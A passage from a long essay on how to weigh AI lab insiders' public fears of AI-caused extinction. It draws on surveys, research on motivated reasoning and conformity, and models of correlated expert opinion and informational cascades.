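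The Harvard figures are useful because Kestin and Soares questioned people before the event began. The audience's average estimate was already 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Some of the gap comes from the later date, and some from the instruction to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But much of it must come from who chooses to attend a weekday evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement in 2024, as had 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

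The event then raised the average estimate by about six points, to 56.9%. People who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The audience may have learned something, or may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. The hour or so of argument appears to have affected the average far less than who chose to attend.

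Opinion can vary widely by employer, even among specialists. In Bensinger's survey of people who studied long-term AI risk, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave, on average, an 80% chance that AI systems would fail to do what their deployers intended, with drastic consequences for the future. Those who named another employer, such as OpenAI or Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, averaged 28%. Both groups had access to the same published arguments, so greater knowledge probably doesn't explain a gap that large. It seems more likely that MIRI attracted people who already agreed with it, or that its staff had persuaded one another.

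In 2017 Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss caused by unsolved safety problems. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who qualified (58%) gave more than 10%. He suggested that the field had changed, but also that his original claim may have been wrong. In September 2026 Coxon and Wang made the same kind of claim about how many of their colleagues are afraid. A well-placed person can overestimate this number, perhaps because frightened people talk to each other more.

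Selection is strongest among people who volunteer a number without being asked. Besides Hubinger's 10%, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher public estimates. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In a company of 3,000 people where only one in twenty thinks the chance is 50% or more, 150 employees could honestly post a figure like Irving's. Newspapers could report every one of those posts, and readers still would not learn what the other 2,850 employees thought.

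Open letters have the same problem. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, has 1,171 signatories, but there is no count of the people who read it and declined to sign. People could also sign it without believing in any particular chance of extinction. Even if the signatories are unrepresentative, the letter shows that more than a thousand insiders take loss of control seriously enough to say so publicly.

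### Telling selection from learning

In one small study, the AI experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those Field emailed. He asked how well they knew concepts such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs with very different aims would all seek some of the same things, including their own survival. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

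Field sees this as a gap in education and concludes that better communication should start with the basic concepts. If he is right, learning these concepts makes people more afraid, and the calm majority haven't learned them. But the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried chose to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came through a Cambridge fellowship, which they presumably joined because the subject concerned them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 when asked whether people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so the link between knowledge and concern depends on the kind of knowledge.

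At Harvard, by contrast, the people who had heard most about AI risk were no more worried at the start of the evening than those who had heard little. Selection may explain this. If those who had heard most came because they knew the subject, and the newcomers came because it already frightened them, the audience would contain few calm newcomers, and it would show no link between knowledge and worry even if the wider population had one. Something similar could happen inside a lab, so even a survey of the entire staff might miss a real effect of knowledge.

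Philosophy has an older example of the same puzzle. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, about 15% accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. An obvious explanation is that believers are more likely to take up the subject. But the specialists also know the arguments for and against God best, so the difference could instead mean that the arguments for God are better than other philosophers realise.

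The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had entered the field and whether their beliefs had changed since. Many said their faith had drawn them to it. Some had changed their minds, and moves from theism to atheism or agnosticism were somewhat more common than moves the other way. So the number of theists in the field suggests that expertise supports belief in God, but the changes of mind point slightly in the opposite direction. The changes are better evidence of how studying the arguments affects people's beliefs, though De Cruz had to rely on respondents' memories, and her survey would have missed anyone who lost their faith and switched to another subject.

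Lab staff have far more chance to learn something new than philosophers of religion, who mostly work with arguments that have been in print for centuries. Lab staff see new models behave in new ways every month. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI insiders are wrong, but it does show that the number who are afraid matters less than how many became afraid after joining and how many stopped being afraid.

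Counting the frightened people in a lab doesn't show whether they arrived afraid or became afraid there. In the lab described earlier, 50 of the 145 recruits arrived afraid and nobody's view changed. Suppose a second lab hires 145 people without any selection, and 7 of them arrive afraid. Over the next two years, 43 of the other 138 become afraid because of what they see. Both labs now have 50 frightened people. In the first lab, their fear is no evidence of danger beyond what the profession already believed, but in the second it might be very strong evidence.

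To tell the two labs apart, researchers would have to start a follow-up survey like the one described earlier before recruits' first day, and keep in touch with those who leave. If 30 of the 43 who became afraid in the second lab then resigned, a survey of the remaining 115 staff would find only 20 frightened people (about 17%) and miss most of the learning.

The best comparison group would be engineers who turned down an offer from a lab, although their reasons for refusing may make them different from those who accepted. In the second lab, 31% of those who arrived unafraid became afraid. If 28% of the comparison group did the same over those two years, public events explain nearly all of the change. If only 5% did, something about working in the lab frightened people.

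Fear that develops after someone joins a lab could still come from working among frightened colleagues. Labs could check by comparing teams that see unreleased models early with teams that see them only at launch. If the first teams became more afraid before a launch, and the others caught up only once they could use the model, the fear would be a response to evidence. An outsider should take that more seriously than any number of posts from people who were already afraid when they were hired. If the teams with early access grew calmer instead, outsiders would have reason to worry less, even if a third of the staff were still afraid.

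## Whether money and commitment bend beliefs, and in which direction

Even researchers who became afraid because of what they saw at work had salaries, shares and reputations at stake at the time. People in that position can sincerely come to believe what suits them through motivated reasoning, which is psychologists' term for judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one has reason to want, usually without noticing. Outsiders should discount insiders' warnings if this bias makes insiders too frightened, but the warnings may deserve extra weight if it makes them too calm.

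### How honest people come to believe what suits them

Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters while they build the case. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember past successes more readily than failures, and may work out a theory of why someone with their personality is bound to succeed. The student also knows of evidence against this conclusion but doesn't think of it. Each step feels like ordinary reasoning, so the student feels objective.

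Wishes have a limited influence on beliefs, because people give up what they want to believe when they can't find decent reasons for it, and strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. Wishes therefore have the most influence where the evidence is weak or mixed. An engineer who wants a bridge to be safe still has to reconcile that with the load calculations. Someone who wants AI to be safe, or wants it to be the most dangerous invention in history, has no accident record or accepted model to check the belief against, and can find plenty of arguments for either view.

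Wanting to be accurate helps to some extent. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to defend their judgement to others thought harder and made fewer errors. But in Philip Tetlock's experiments, this worked only if people were told before they saw the evidence that they would have to defend their judgement. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgement, made no difference. A lab employee who has absorbed years of evidence before a journalist asks for a probability is in much the same position as the people Tetlock told afterwards.

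### Sides handed out at random

Showing that a wish caused a belief is hard because people often choose the side they already agree with. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) avoided this problem in *Creating Convergence* by assigning sides at random. They put 98 business students into pairs and gave everyone the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each student predicted how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a reward for coming close.

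The students had nothing to gain by exaggerating, but those playing the motorcyclist predicted that the judge would award an average of $21,783 more than those playing the driver predicted. The judge had awarded $30,560. Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Among them the gap was only $4,676, and 96% of the pairs settled out of court, compared with 65% of the pairs who had made no list. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were not.

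It also matters when people learn which side they are on. Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe a 1995 version of the experiment in which some students learned their side before reading the file and others after reading it and making their predictions. Students who knew their side from the start more often failed to settle. The researchers had expected this because they thought it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and got largely the same results.

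Some insiders, such as Hubinger, Christiano and Kokotajlo, feared AI before they joined a lab. Their early fear can't reflect anything they saw inside, but lab shares can't have caused it either, because they didn't have any when they first read the arguments. They may have had other reasons to want the danger to be real. Hubinger, for example, worked at MIRI, which exists because of that danger.

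Students in a classroom might be easier to sway than people who argue for a living. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at four international debating competitions, where 473 debaters argued about 19 motions, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union. The organisers assigned sides at random, and the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely it was that certain facts were true. One was whether more than 35% of the Britons in a 2018 survey thought that Europe's border-free zone had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. To measure the debaters' confidence in the position rather than in their own skill, the researchers also asked how likely the motion's supporters were to win most of the debates in other rooms. Accurate answers improved the debaters'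 chances of winning a cash prize.

Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters for the motion thought the facts that helped it were 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated their side's chance of winning in other rooms about 6 points higher. Neither an hour of listening to the other side nor raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros changed either gap much. More experienced and more successful debaters shifted less on the facts but just as much on their side's chances. But the debaters hardly changed how they divided money between charities, so arguing for a side affected their beliefs more clearly than their values.

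These shifts are about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. A 7-point gap means each side has moved about 3.5 points, say from 50% to 53.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.15. If the pressure works the same way on small probabilities, it would turn a 10% estimate of extinction into about 11%, or 9% in the other direction. A career is a much bigger commitment than 15 minutes of preparation, and nobody has measured how much stronger its effect is. But to turn an unbiased 1% estimate into 10%, a career would have to multiply the odds by 11.

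Schwardmann and colleagues also found that the effect arose partly because the debaters had put more work into arguments for their own side and did not fully allow for this when they judged the case. Something similar could happen at a lab even if nobody there cared about money. A safety researcher spends the working day thinking of ways AI could go wrong, while a product manager spends it thinking of uses for AI. Each will have more arguments for one side and may take this as a sign that the evidence favors that side.

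### Experts who were sincere and wrong

Bankers who turned home loans into bonds before the crash of 2008 are a useful comparison, because many people assume they saw it coming. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public records to trace the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage bond business, chosen from people registered for the industry's main conference in 2006. They compared these managers with 400 analysts who covered the shares of companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't work in property.

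Managers who knew a crash was coming should have sold their homes, or at least stopped buying. But in 2005, near the top of the market, the mortgage managers who owned homes made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home for every 100 people, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers, although the difference from the lawyers could be due to chance. The managers also did not sell more than the others before prices fell. Their buying and selling from 2000 to 2010 left them worse off than if they had kept the homes they started with, and the gap was larger for them than for the analysts.

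The managers also had more money to spend. Their average recorded income when they bought homes was 37% higher in the boom than before it, while the analysts' was 16% higher. Some may have bought a bigger house just because they could afford it. But they sold many of these homes in 2007 and 2008, which suggests they had expected the good years to last. Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so they can't rule out that some managers had bet against housing.

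These purchases put the managers' own money at risk, so they are good evidence that most of the managers sincerely expected the market to hold up. They were wrong, even though they were experts who were close to the data. It is less clear whether their jobs caused the mistake. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests can't separate the possible causes, and that even an unbiased person with the same information might have missed the bubble. But one comparison fits motivated reasoning. Managers whose firms created and sold mortgage bonds did worse with their own homes than managers whose firms bought the bonds, although both groups knew the market well.

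Nobody can check AI insiders' fears in the same way, because no investment pays off after extinction. Someone who expects to die by 2030 might save less for retirement, but so might someone who expects to be very rich by then.

Toxicologists are closer to AI researchers in that they also have to judge dangers they can't directly measure. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared how experts and the public judge the risks of chemicals. A shorter version of the article (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, with Kraus's surname given as Neil) reports that 170 members of the Society of Toxicology took part. Those who worked in industry thought chemicals more benign than those who worked for universities or the government did. Surveys in Britain and Canada gave similar results. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* found more favourable attitudes to chemicals in British industry than in universities,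 and *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their employer, sex and general outlook.

These toxicologists weren't randomly assigned to their employers, so people who already thought chemicals were safe may simply have been more willing to work for chemical companies. Their opinions of animal tests are more revealing. Industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on people. But when a test indicated that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to have less confidence than the others that the result applied to people. Kunda's account predicts this, because people look harder for faults in evidence they dislike. But the pattern could also be innocent, because someone who has good reason to think that most chemicals are harmless should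 be more suspicious of evidence that one is harmful.

In both studies, the experts whose industry depended on the product were more optimistic about it, like the sponsored drug researchers and the Challenger managers. If AI labs are like other industries, their staff should underestimate the danger. But few other industries tell the public that their product might kill everyone, so the usual pattern may not apply.

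### Which way the pressure runs at an AI lab

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks that some people in AI have incentives to sound alarmed. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch written during the fight over SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, he says that fear can help large companies win rules that burden their competitors, including those who give their models away. It can also excite investors by suggesting that the technology is powerful enough to destroy the world and therefore valuable. It attracts attention, lets a company or a politician pose as the saviour, and creates work for businesses that help others follow the rules.

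Most of these are reasons to say AI is dangerous rather than to believe it. Ng also describes how belief could follow. People make a mild statement about the dangers, get praise and attention, say something stronger, and then feel they have to stay consistent with it. The debating experiment makes this plausible, since arguing for a side changed what people believed within minutes. Ng concedes that it is hard to guess what drives any particular person, and says he would rather argue about policies. He is also open about favouring open-source AI, which strict safety rules could restrict.

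Safety researchers also have an incentive to believe that the danger is great, because their funding and status depend on it. If the leader of a safety team concluded that the problem was minor, the team would soon have trouble justifying so many people and so much computing power.

Money and commitment can also push insiders towards calm. Staff who own shares have a financial reason to worry that other people's fear will lead to a ban or strict limits on new models. They have little financial reason to worry about extinction itself, since they would be dead too. A company that is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is, wants customers to trust its products. It also needs to hire people, and though some engineers join a lab because they are worried, others refuse to work there for the same reason. Apart from money, hardly anyone wants to believe that their work may kill their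 own children. A researcher who comes to believe this has to resign, live with it or find a reason why the work is still right, and it is easier to conclude that the danger is small.

So the pressure depends on a person's job. Alarm suits Hubinger's career better than it suited Coxon's, because Coxon worked on making models more capable. Coxon's fear is therefore somewhat better evidence in this respect, although the attention he received shows that warnings also bring rewards to people who aren't safety researchers.

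The direction of the pressure can matter a great deal. Suppose an insider with nothing at stake would be afraid with probability 0.8 if a well-informed estimate of the risk would be high, and 0.4 if it would not. Now suppose calm suits the insider. If Kunda is right, people can talk themselves out of fear more easily when there are good reasons to be calm. Say three-quarters of frightened insiders do so if the estimate would not be high, but only a quarter if it would. The probabilities of fear fall to 0.6 and 0.1, so the likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 6. If alarm suits the insider instead, suppose a quarter of calm insiders talk themselves into fear if the estimate would not be high, and three-quarters if it would. The table shows where an outsider who starts at 10%, as in the earlier examples, ends up in each case.

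| What suits the insider | Chance of fear if a well-informed estimate would be high | Chance of fear if it would not | They voice fear: 10% becomes | They voice calm: 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% | 3.6% |
| Calm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% | 4.7% |
| Alarm | 0.95 | 0.55 | 16% | 1.2% |

Fear or calm is stronger evidence when the person had a motive to feel the opposite, and for fear the difference is large. But the large effect in the middle row depends on wishful thinking being harder when the danger is great. If reassuring arguments are equally easy to find whether the danger is great or modest, half of the frightened insiders might talk themselves out of their fear in both cases. The probabilities of hearing fear would then be 0.4 and 0.2, and hearing it would again raise the estimate only to 18%. AI may be closer to this case, because people can find respectable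 arguments for almost any estimate.

### Does fear sell AI?

Most AI companies have not warned that AI could cause extinction. This is evidence against the simplest marketing theory, which holds that companies give such warnings to make AI look powerful and so raise sales and share prices. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. The same year, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China have not marketed their models with warnings of extinction either. Elon Musk is the main exception among the heads of the largest technology companies.

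The record of companies that issue warnings is mixed. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product, he said he didn't think people would go extinct. Amodei published a long, hopeful essay about AI's benefits in October 2024, while Anthropic was raising money. This suggests that executives thought optimism would sell better. But in 2026 Amodei's warnings became more severe just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Anyone who says the 2026 warnings were meant to attract investors would need to explain why Anthropic tried optimism two years earlier.

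This comparison is still consistent with a narrower theory: fear might be useless to Meta but valuable to Anthropic, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company. A firm that sells safety gains if customers and governments think the alternatives are dangerous, and it gains more if its rivals don't make the same promise. This is Ng's point about playing the saviour. Meta's calm is no more neutral than Anthropic's alarm, since Meta and Mistral both built their reputations in AI partly by letting people download their models, which strict safety rules might have stopped. Like the toxicologists, the companies on both sides hold views that fit their business, so outsiders shouldn't use Meta's calm to correct for Anthropic's alarm.

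The theory of regulatory capture makes a clearer prediction, that leading labs encourage fear to get rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. SB-1047 would have been a good opportunity, since it applied only to developers of very expensive models, and a large company could have complied more easily than a small one. Yet in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, and California's governor vetoed it. The companies may have wanted different rules, perhaps federal ones that they could help to write, but leading labs that had talked about extinction still opposed or weakened a bill that fitted the theory rather well.

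Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down looks like better evidence of his sincerity, because it resembles a statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms the speaker's interests if others believe it. Businesses deciding whether to give AI agents access to their computer systems might hesitate after hearing that such models might soon be able to take over the internet. If governments responded by slowing every lab down, Anthropic would also have to wait longer for its next products.

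But Anthropic may have little to lose from a joint slowdown. It would hurt a company near the front less than one that is trying to catch up, and it could even protect the leader's position. Amodei had also said that pacing need not stop training or technical progress, so he was not asking Anthropic to give up much. And Anthropic loses almost no progress by making the call unless the other companies agree to it. Slowing down alone would certainly have set Anthropic back a long way, and there was no sign that it did so. METR estimated two months later that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Still, the call is evidence against the idea that Amodei says only what helps sales.

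### Newport's dilemma

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the labs are acting wrongly whether or not they are sincere. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls their warnings "doom trolling" and asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its best-selling pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport argues that if the labs believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop at once and do everything they can to stop the other labs. If they don't believe them, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

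The comparison with Ford leaves out the main reason labs give for carrying on. If Ford stopped making its trucks, nobody would burn in one, whatever other carmakers did. But if Anthropic stopped, another company could still build a superintelligence that killed everyone, including Anthropic's staff and customers. People at a lab can therefore believe, without contradiction, that AI is extremely dangerous and that their own work makes a catastrophe less likely, though much depends on whether the second belief is true.

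Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 12% if a careful lab stays out of the race to build superintelligence. If the lab joins, it has a 30% chance of finishing first, in which case the risk is 8%. If someone else finishes first, the risk is still 12%. The overall risk is then 10.8%, so joining lowers it by 1.2 percentage points. But another strong competitor may make everyone hurry. If that adds 2 points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 12.8%, and joining has raised the risk by 0.8 points.

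The lab would have to estimate how much safer it is than its rivals, how likely it is to win, how much it speeds up the race, and whether it could persuade governments to stop the race if it weren't taking part. Nobody knows any of these things. The lab would also have to compare taking part with the best alternative, which may be campaigning for a ban rather than just quitting. Newport is too quick to say that only one answer is moral, but his demand that a lab try to stop the others is reasonable even if that lab keeps building AI itself.

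### Why "better us than them" deserves more suspicion

Motivated reasoning is more likely to distort insiders' belief that their own lab should build AI than their belief that AI is dangerous. Fear of AI, taken alone, is a reason for a lab employee to leave. But an employee who also believes "better us than them" can stay in a fascinating, well-paid job and feel that staying is the responsible choice. Outsiders should ask for better evidence when a belief justifies what someone would like to do anyway.

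The evidence that the world would be worse off without Anthropic is also harder to check than the evidence that AI is dangerous. People outside the labs can study how models behave, and many with no stake in a lab, such as Bengio, have concluded that the danger is serious. But nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and to judge whether it would be worse, the staff also have to compare their own character with that of their rivals. The students in the mock lawsuit did this badly, since they expected bias in their opponents but not in themselves. Coxon noticed something similar at Anthropic, where he thought talk about OpenAI and China sometimes became paranoid.

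The history of the labs gives more reason for doubt. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all said they wanted to make AI safe. If people at each lab believe theirs is the most careful, those at three or more of the labs are wrong. The more modest belief that one's own lab is better than the worst competitor could be true at nearly all of them. But each new lab also gave the others another competitor and so more reason to hurry.

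Some people who support "better us than them", such as Alexander, would not profit from it, so it is unfair to dismiss the belief as an excuse. Someone who wants to reduce the risk might also sincerely join a lab because of this belief, and might have taken a worse-paid job elsewhere if the argument had favored that. Even so, the people best placed to know how careful a lab is also have the most reason to overestimate its care.

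The fear can also be more comfortable for a researcher who thinks that AI may kill everyone and that only careful people like their colleagues can prevent it. Those beliefs make their job seem like the most important in the world, so the fear no longer conflicts with the job and may be part of what makes it attractive. Not every frightened insider, therefore, has had to overcome a wish to be calm. Someone who has concluded that their own lab should stop is more likely to have done so.

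Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is also relevant here. In the example above, a careful lab lowered the risk only because superintelligence was less dangerous in its hands, at 8% instead of 12%. If no lab knows how to align such a system, that difference may be much smaller, and Anthropic's good intentions would do little to offset how much it speeds up the race.

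## Whether many insiders count as many witnesses

When people's mistakes are unrelated, asking more people can remove most of the error, because one person's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. Mistakes inside a lab may not cancel this way, because a belief that suits one safety researcher probably suits the whole team, and colleagues read the same papers and hear each other's opinions. So the 1,171 signatures on the July letter, and the series of posts that followed Coxon's, may be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

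### What a hundred opinions are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources would be as informative as a set of dependent ones. Suppose n insiders each estimate the risk, and each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors are typically the same size, with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. If r is 0, knowing one person's error gives no clue to another's. If r is 1, everyone makes the same error. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of k independent estimates has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

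k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| People who agree | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between insiders is r, any number of them counts as at most 1/r independent witnesses. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two, and everyone after the first ten adds almost nothing.

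The number of independent witnesses makes a large difference to the outsider in the earlier examples, who started with a 10% chance that a well-informed estimate of the risk would be high. One insider's fear, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raised that chance to 14%. As a rough guide, two independent witnesses multiply the odds by 1.5 twice, which raises the chance to 20%, and nine raise it to 81%. An outsider who treated a hundred colleagues as independent witnesses would become practically certain that the estimate would be high.

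Experts' opinions are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell. All thirteen used the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. At that level, thirteen people count as 1.6 independent witnesses. Studies of doctors, economic modellers and sports forecasters found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

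Some of these figures may overstate how dependent the experts were. The formula requires the correlation between people's errors, but experts also agree when they are all correct. For the same reason, agreement among insiders does not show that they copied one another. Nobody can calculate r for forecasts of extinction, because nobody knows the right answer.

Still, a lab has all the usual causes of correlated errors. Broomell and Budescu list shared information, similar training and methods, and open discussion of each other's views. They also cite a finding that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than adding a more accurate one who thinks like everybody else. If a hundred colleagues with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent witnesses, adding another such colleague leaves the total at about two, while adding an equally accurate person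 whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to about three.

### Followers who choose their leaders well

Goldman's guru, whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes, is the extreme case of dependence. Let H again be the hypothesis that a well-informed estimate of the risk would be high, and suppose the guru believes it. A disciple's agreement then adds evidence only if this ratio is above 1:

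P(disciple believes H | guru believes H, and H is true) / P(disciple believes H | guru believes H, and H is false).

A blind disciple agrees with the guru in either case, so both probabilities are 1 and the disciple adds nothing.

Other philosophers have replied that few followers are blind. David Coady argued in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that a follower may have good reasons for trusting one leader over another, in which case the choice of leader is itself some evidence. Jennifer Lackey pointed out in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people who rely on someone else's opinion can still examine it critically and reject it if it looks wrong.

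Suppose an outsider thinks a leader is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. The leader's belief in H then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If a follower who is four times as likely to pick a good leader as a poor one adopts this leader's view, the outsider should raise the chance that the leader is good from 50% to 80%. The likelihood ratio then rises to about 4.6, even though the follower has never examined H.

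But even a thousand discerning followers could at most convince the outsider that the leader is good, and a good leader's belief has a ratio of 9. Their support gives the outsider more reason to trust the leader's judgement, without adding to the evidence behind it.

Lab staff are well placed to see which colleagues run careful experiments and understand how models behave. They have much less evidence about who is good at forecasting the end of the world. Coady's reply therefore supports giving some weight to junior staff who defer to Hubinger on whether anyone has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and less to those who defer to him on the 10% figure.

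### How sensible people can follow one another into error

Agreement can become uninformative even when nobody is a disciple. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades, in which a series of sensible people each follow those before them and so add no information of their own.

Someone tosses a coin to choose between two jars. The white jar holds two white balls and a black one, and the black jar holds two black balls and a white one. People take turns drawing a ball from the chosen jar in private, putting it back, and announcing which jar they think it is.

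Ana draws a white ball and guesses the white jar, so everyone can infer what she drew. Ben also draws white and makes the same guess. If he had drawn black, the evidence would have been evenly balanced, and we can assume he would have gone by his own ball. Then Carla draws a black ball. She now knows of two white balls and one black, so she should guess the white jar. She would have made the same guess if she had drawn white, so nobody can infer her draw from her guess. Everyone after her is in the same position.

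A hundred people may end up announcing the white jar based on only two draws. The chance that they are right is still 80%, as it was after Ben spoke, so about one cascade in five settles on the wrong jar. If all hundred had shown their balls instead, the majority color would have indicated the wrong jar less than one time in a thousand.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran this game with paid students and published the results in 1997. Cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some of them settled on the wrong answer.

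The theory also implies that cascades are fragile. Only two draws support the hundred guesses, so one person with better evidence can overturn them all by showing it to the others. A person who gives reasons is therefore more useful than one who only agrees. When Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here", he was stating a conclusion, although he also added what he knew about Anthropic's lack of a plan. Marks's thread came closer to sharing the evidence itself.

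### Agreeing aloud

Carla sincerely believes what she announces, whereas many people in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s said things they didn't believe. Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for him, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake, but those in the group repeated the majority's error about a third of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

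Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and published the results in 2023. Their participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. Paying them for correct answers reduced this to 25%. When the questions were about political opinions instead of lines, people went along with the group 38% of the time.

Some of Asch's participants came to doubt what they saw, but others told him they knew the group was wrong and hadn't wanted to stand out. Participants conformed much less when they wrote their answers in private, or when one other person in the room gave the right answer. So public agreement can overstate how many people hold a belief, especially if nobody dissents.

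Unlike Asch's participants, who had to answer, lab employees did not have to post about extinction. An employee who disagreed with Coxon could say nothing. Social pressure in September is therefore more likely to have kept doubters quiet than to have made them pretend to be afraid, and outsiders reading the posts had no way to count the quiet doubters.

The pressure can also keep frightened people quiet. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for when people misrepresent what they want because of what others might think. People can hide their beliefs in the same way. Kuran had already used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people had hidden their opposition, and each person who protested made it safer for others to join.

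Suppose ten employees are all privately afraid. One will speak up regardless, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. A single resignation can then lead all ten to speak within a day. But if the second employee is on holiday, only the first speaks, even though all ten are still afraid. From outside, all ten speaking out would look much like a cascade, in which people take their belief from those who spoke before them, but these ten already held the belief before anyone spoke.

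People hide different views from different audiences. Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies the culture of the AI industry, told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" is an insult among Silicon Valley's start-ups and investors, though less so at the labs, where many researchers hold such views. She also said that an executive who didn't care much about safety might pretend to, because the best researchers do care and might otherwise refuse to join. A lab's executives may therefore be less sincere than its staff when they agree that AI is dangerous.

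### Did Coxon's colleagues follow him?

The order of the posts looks a little like a cascade, because Hubinger, Wolfe and Wang had each seen at least one colleague speak first. Hubinger was replying to Coxon. According to the timestamps Zeteo collected, Wolfe responded to Hubinger's post about three hours later, and Wang quoted Coxon that afternoon.

Some of the publicity was planned. paddo reports that a Wall Street Journal article quoting Coxon appeared 18 minutes before his thread, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. The planning helps explain why so many people saw the thread, but not why staff at Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with it.

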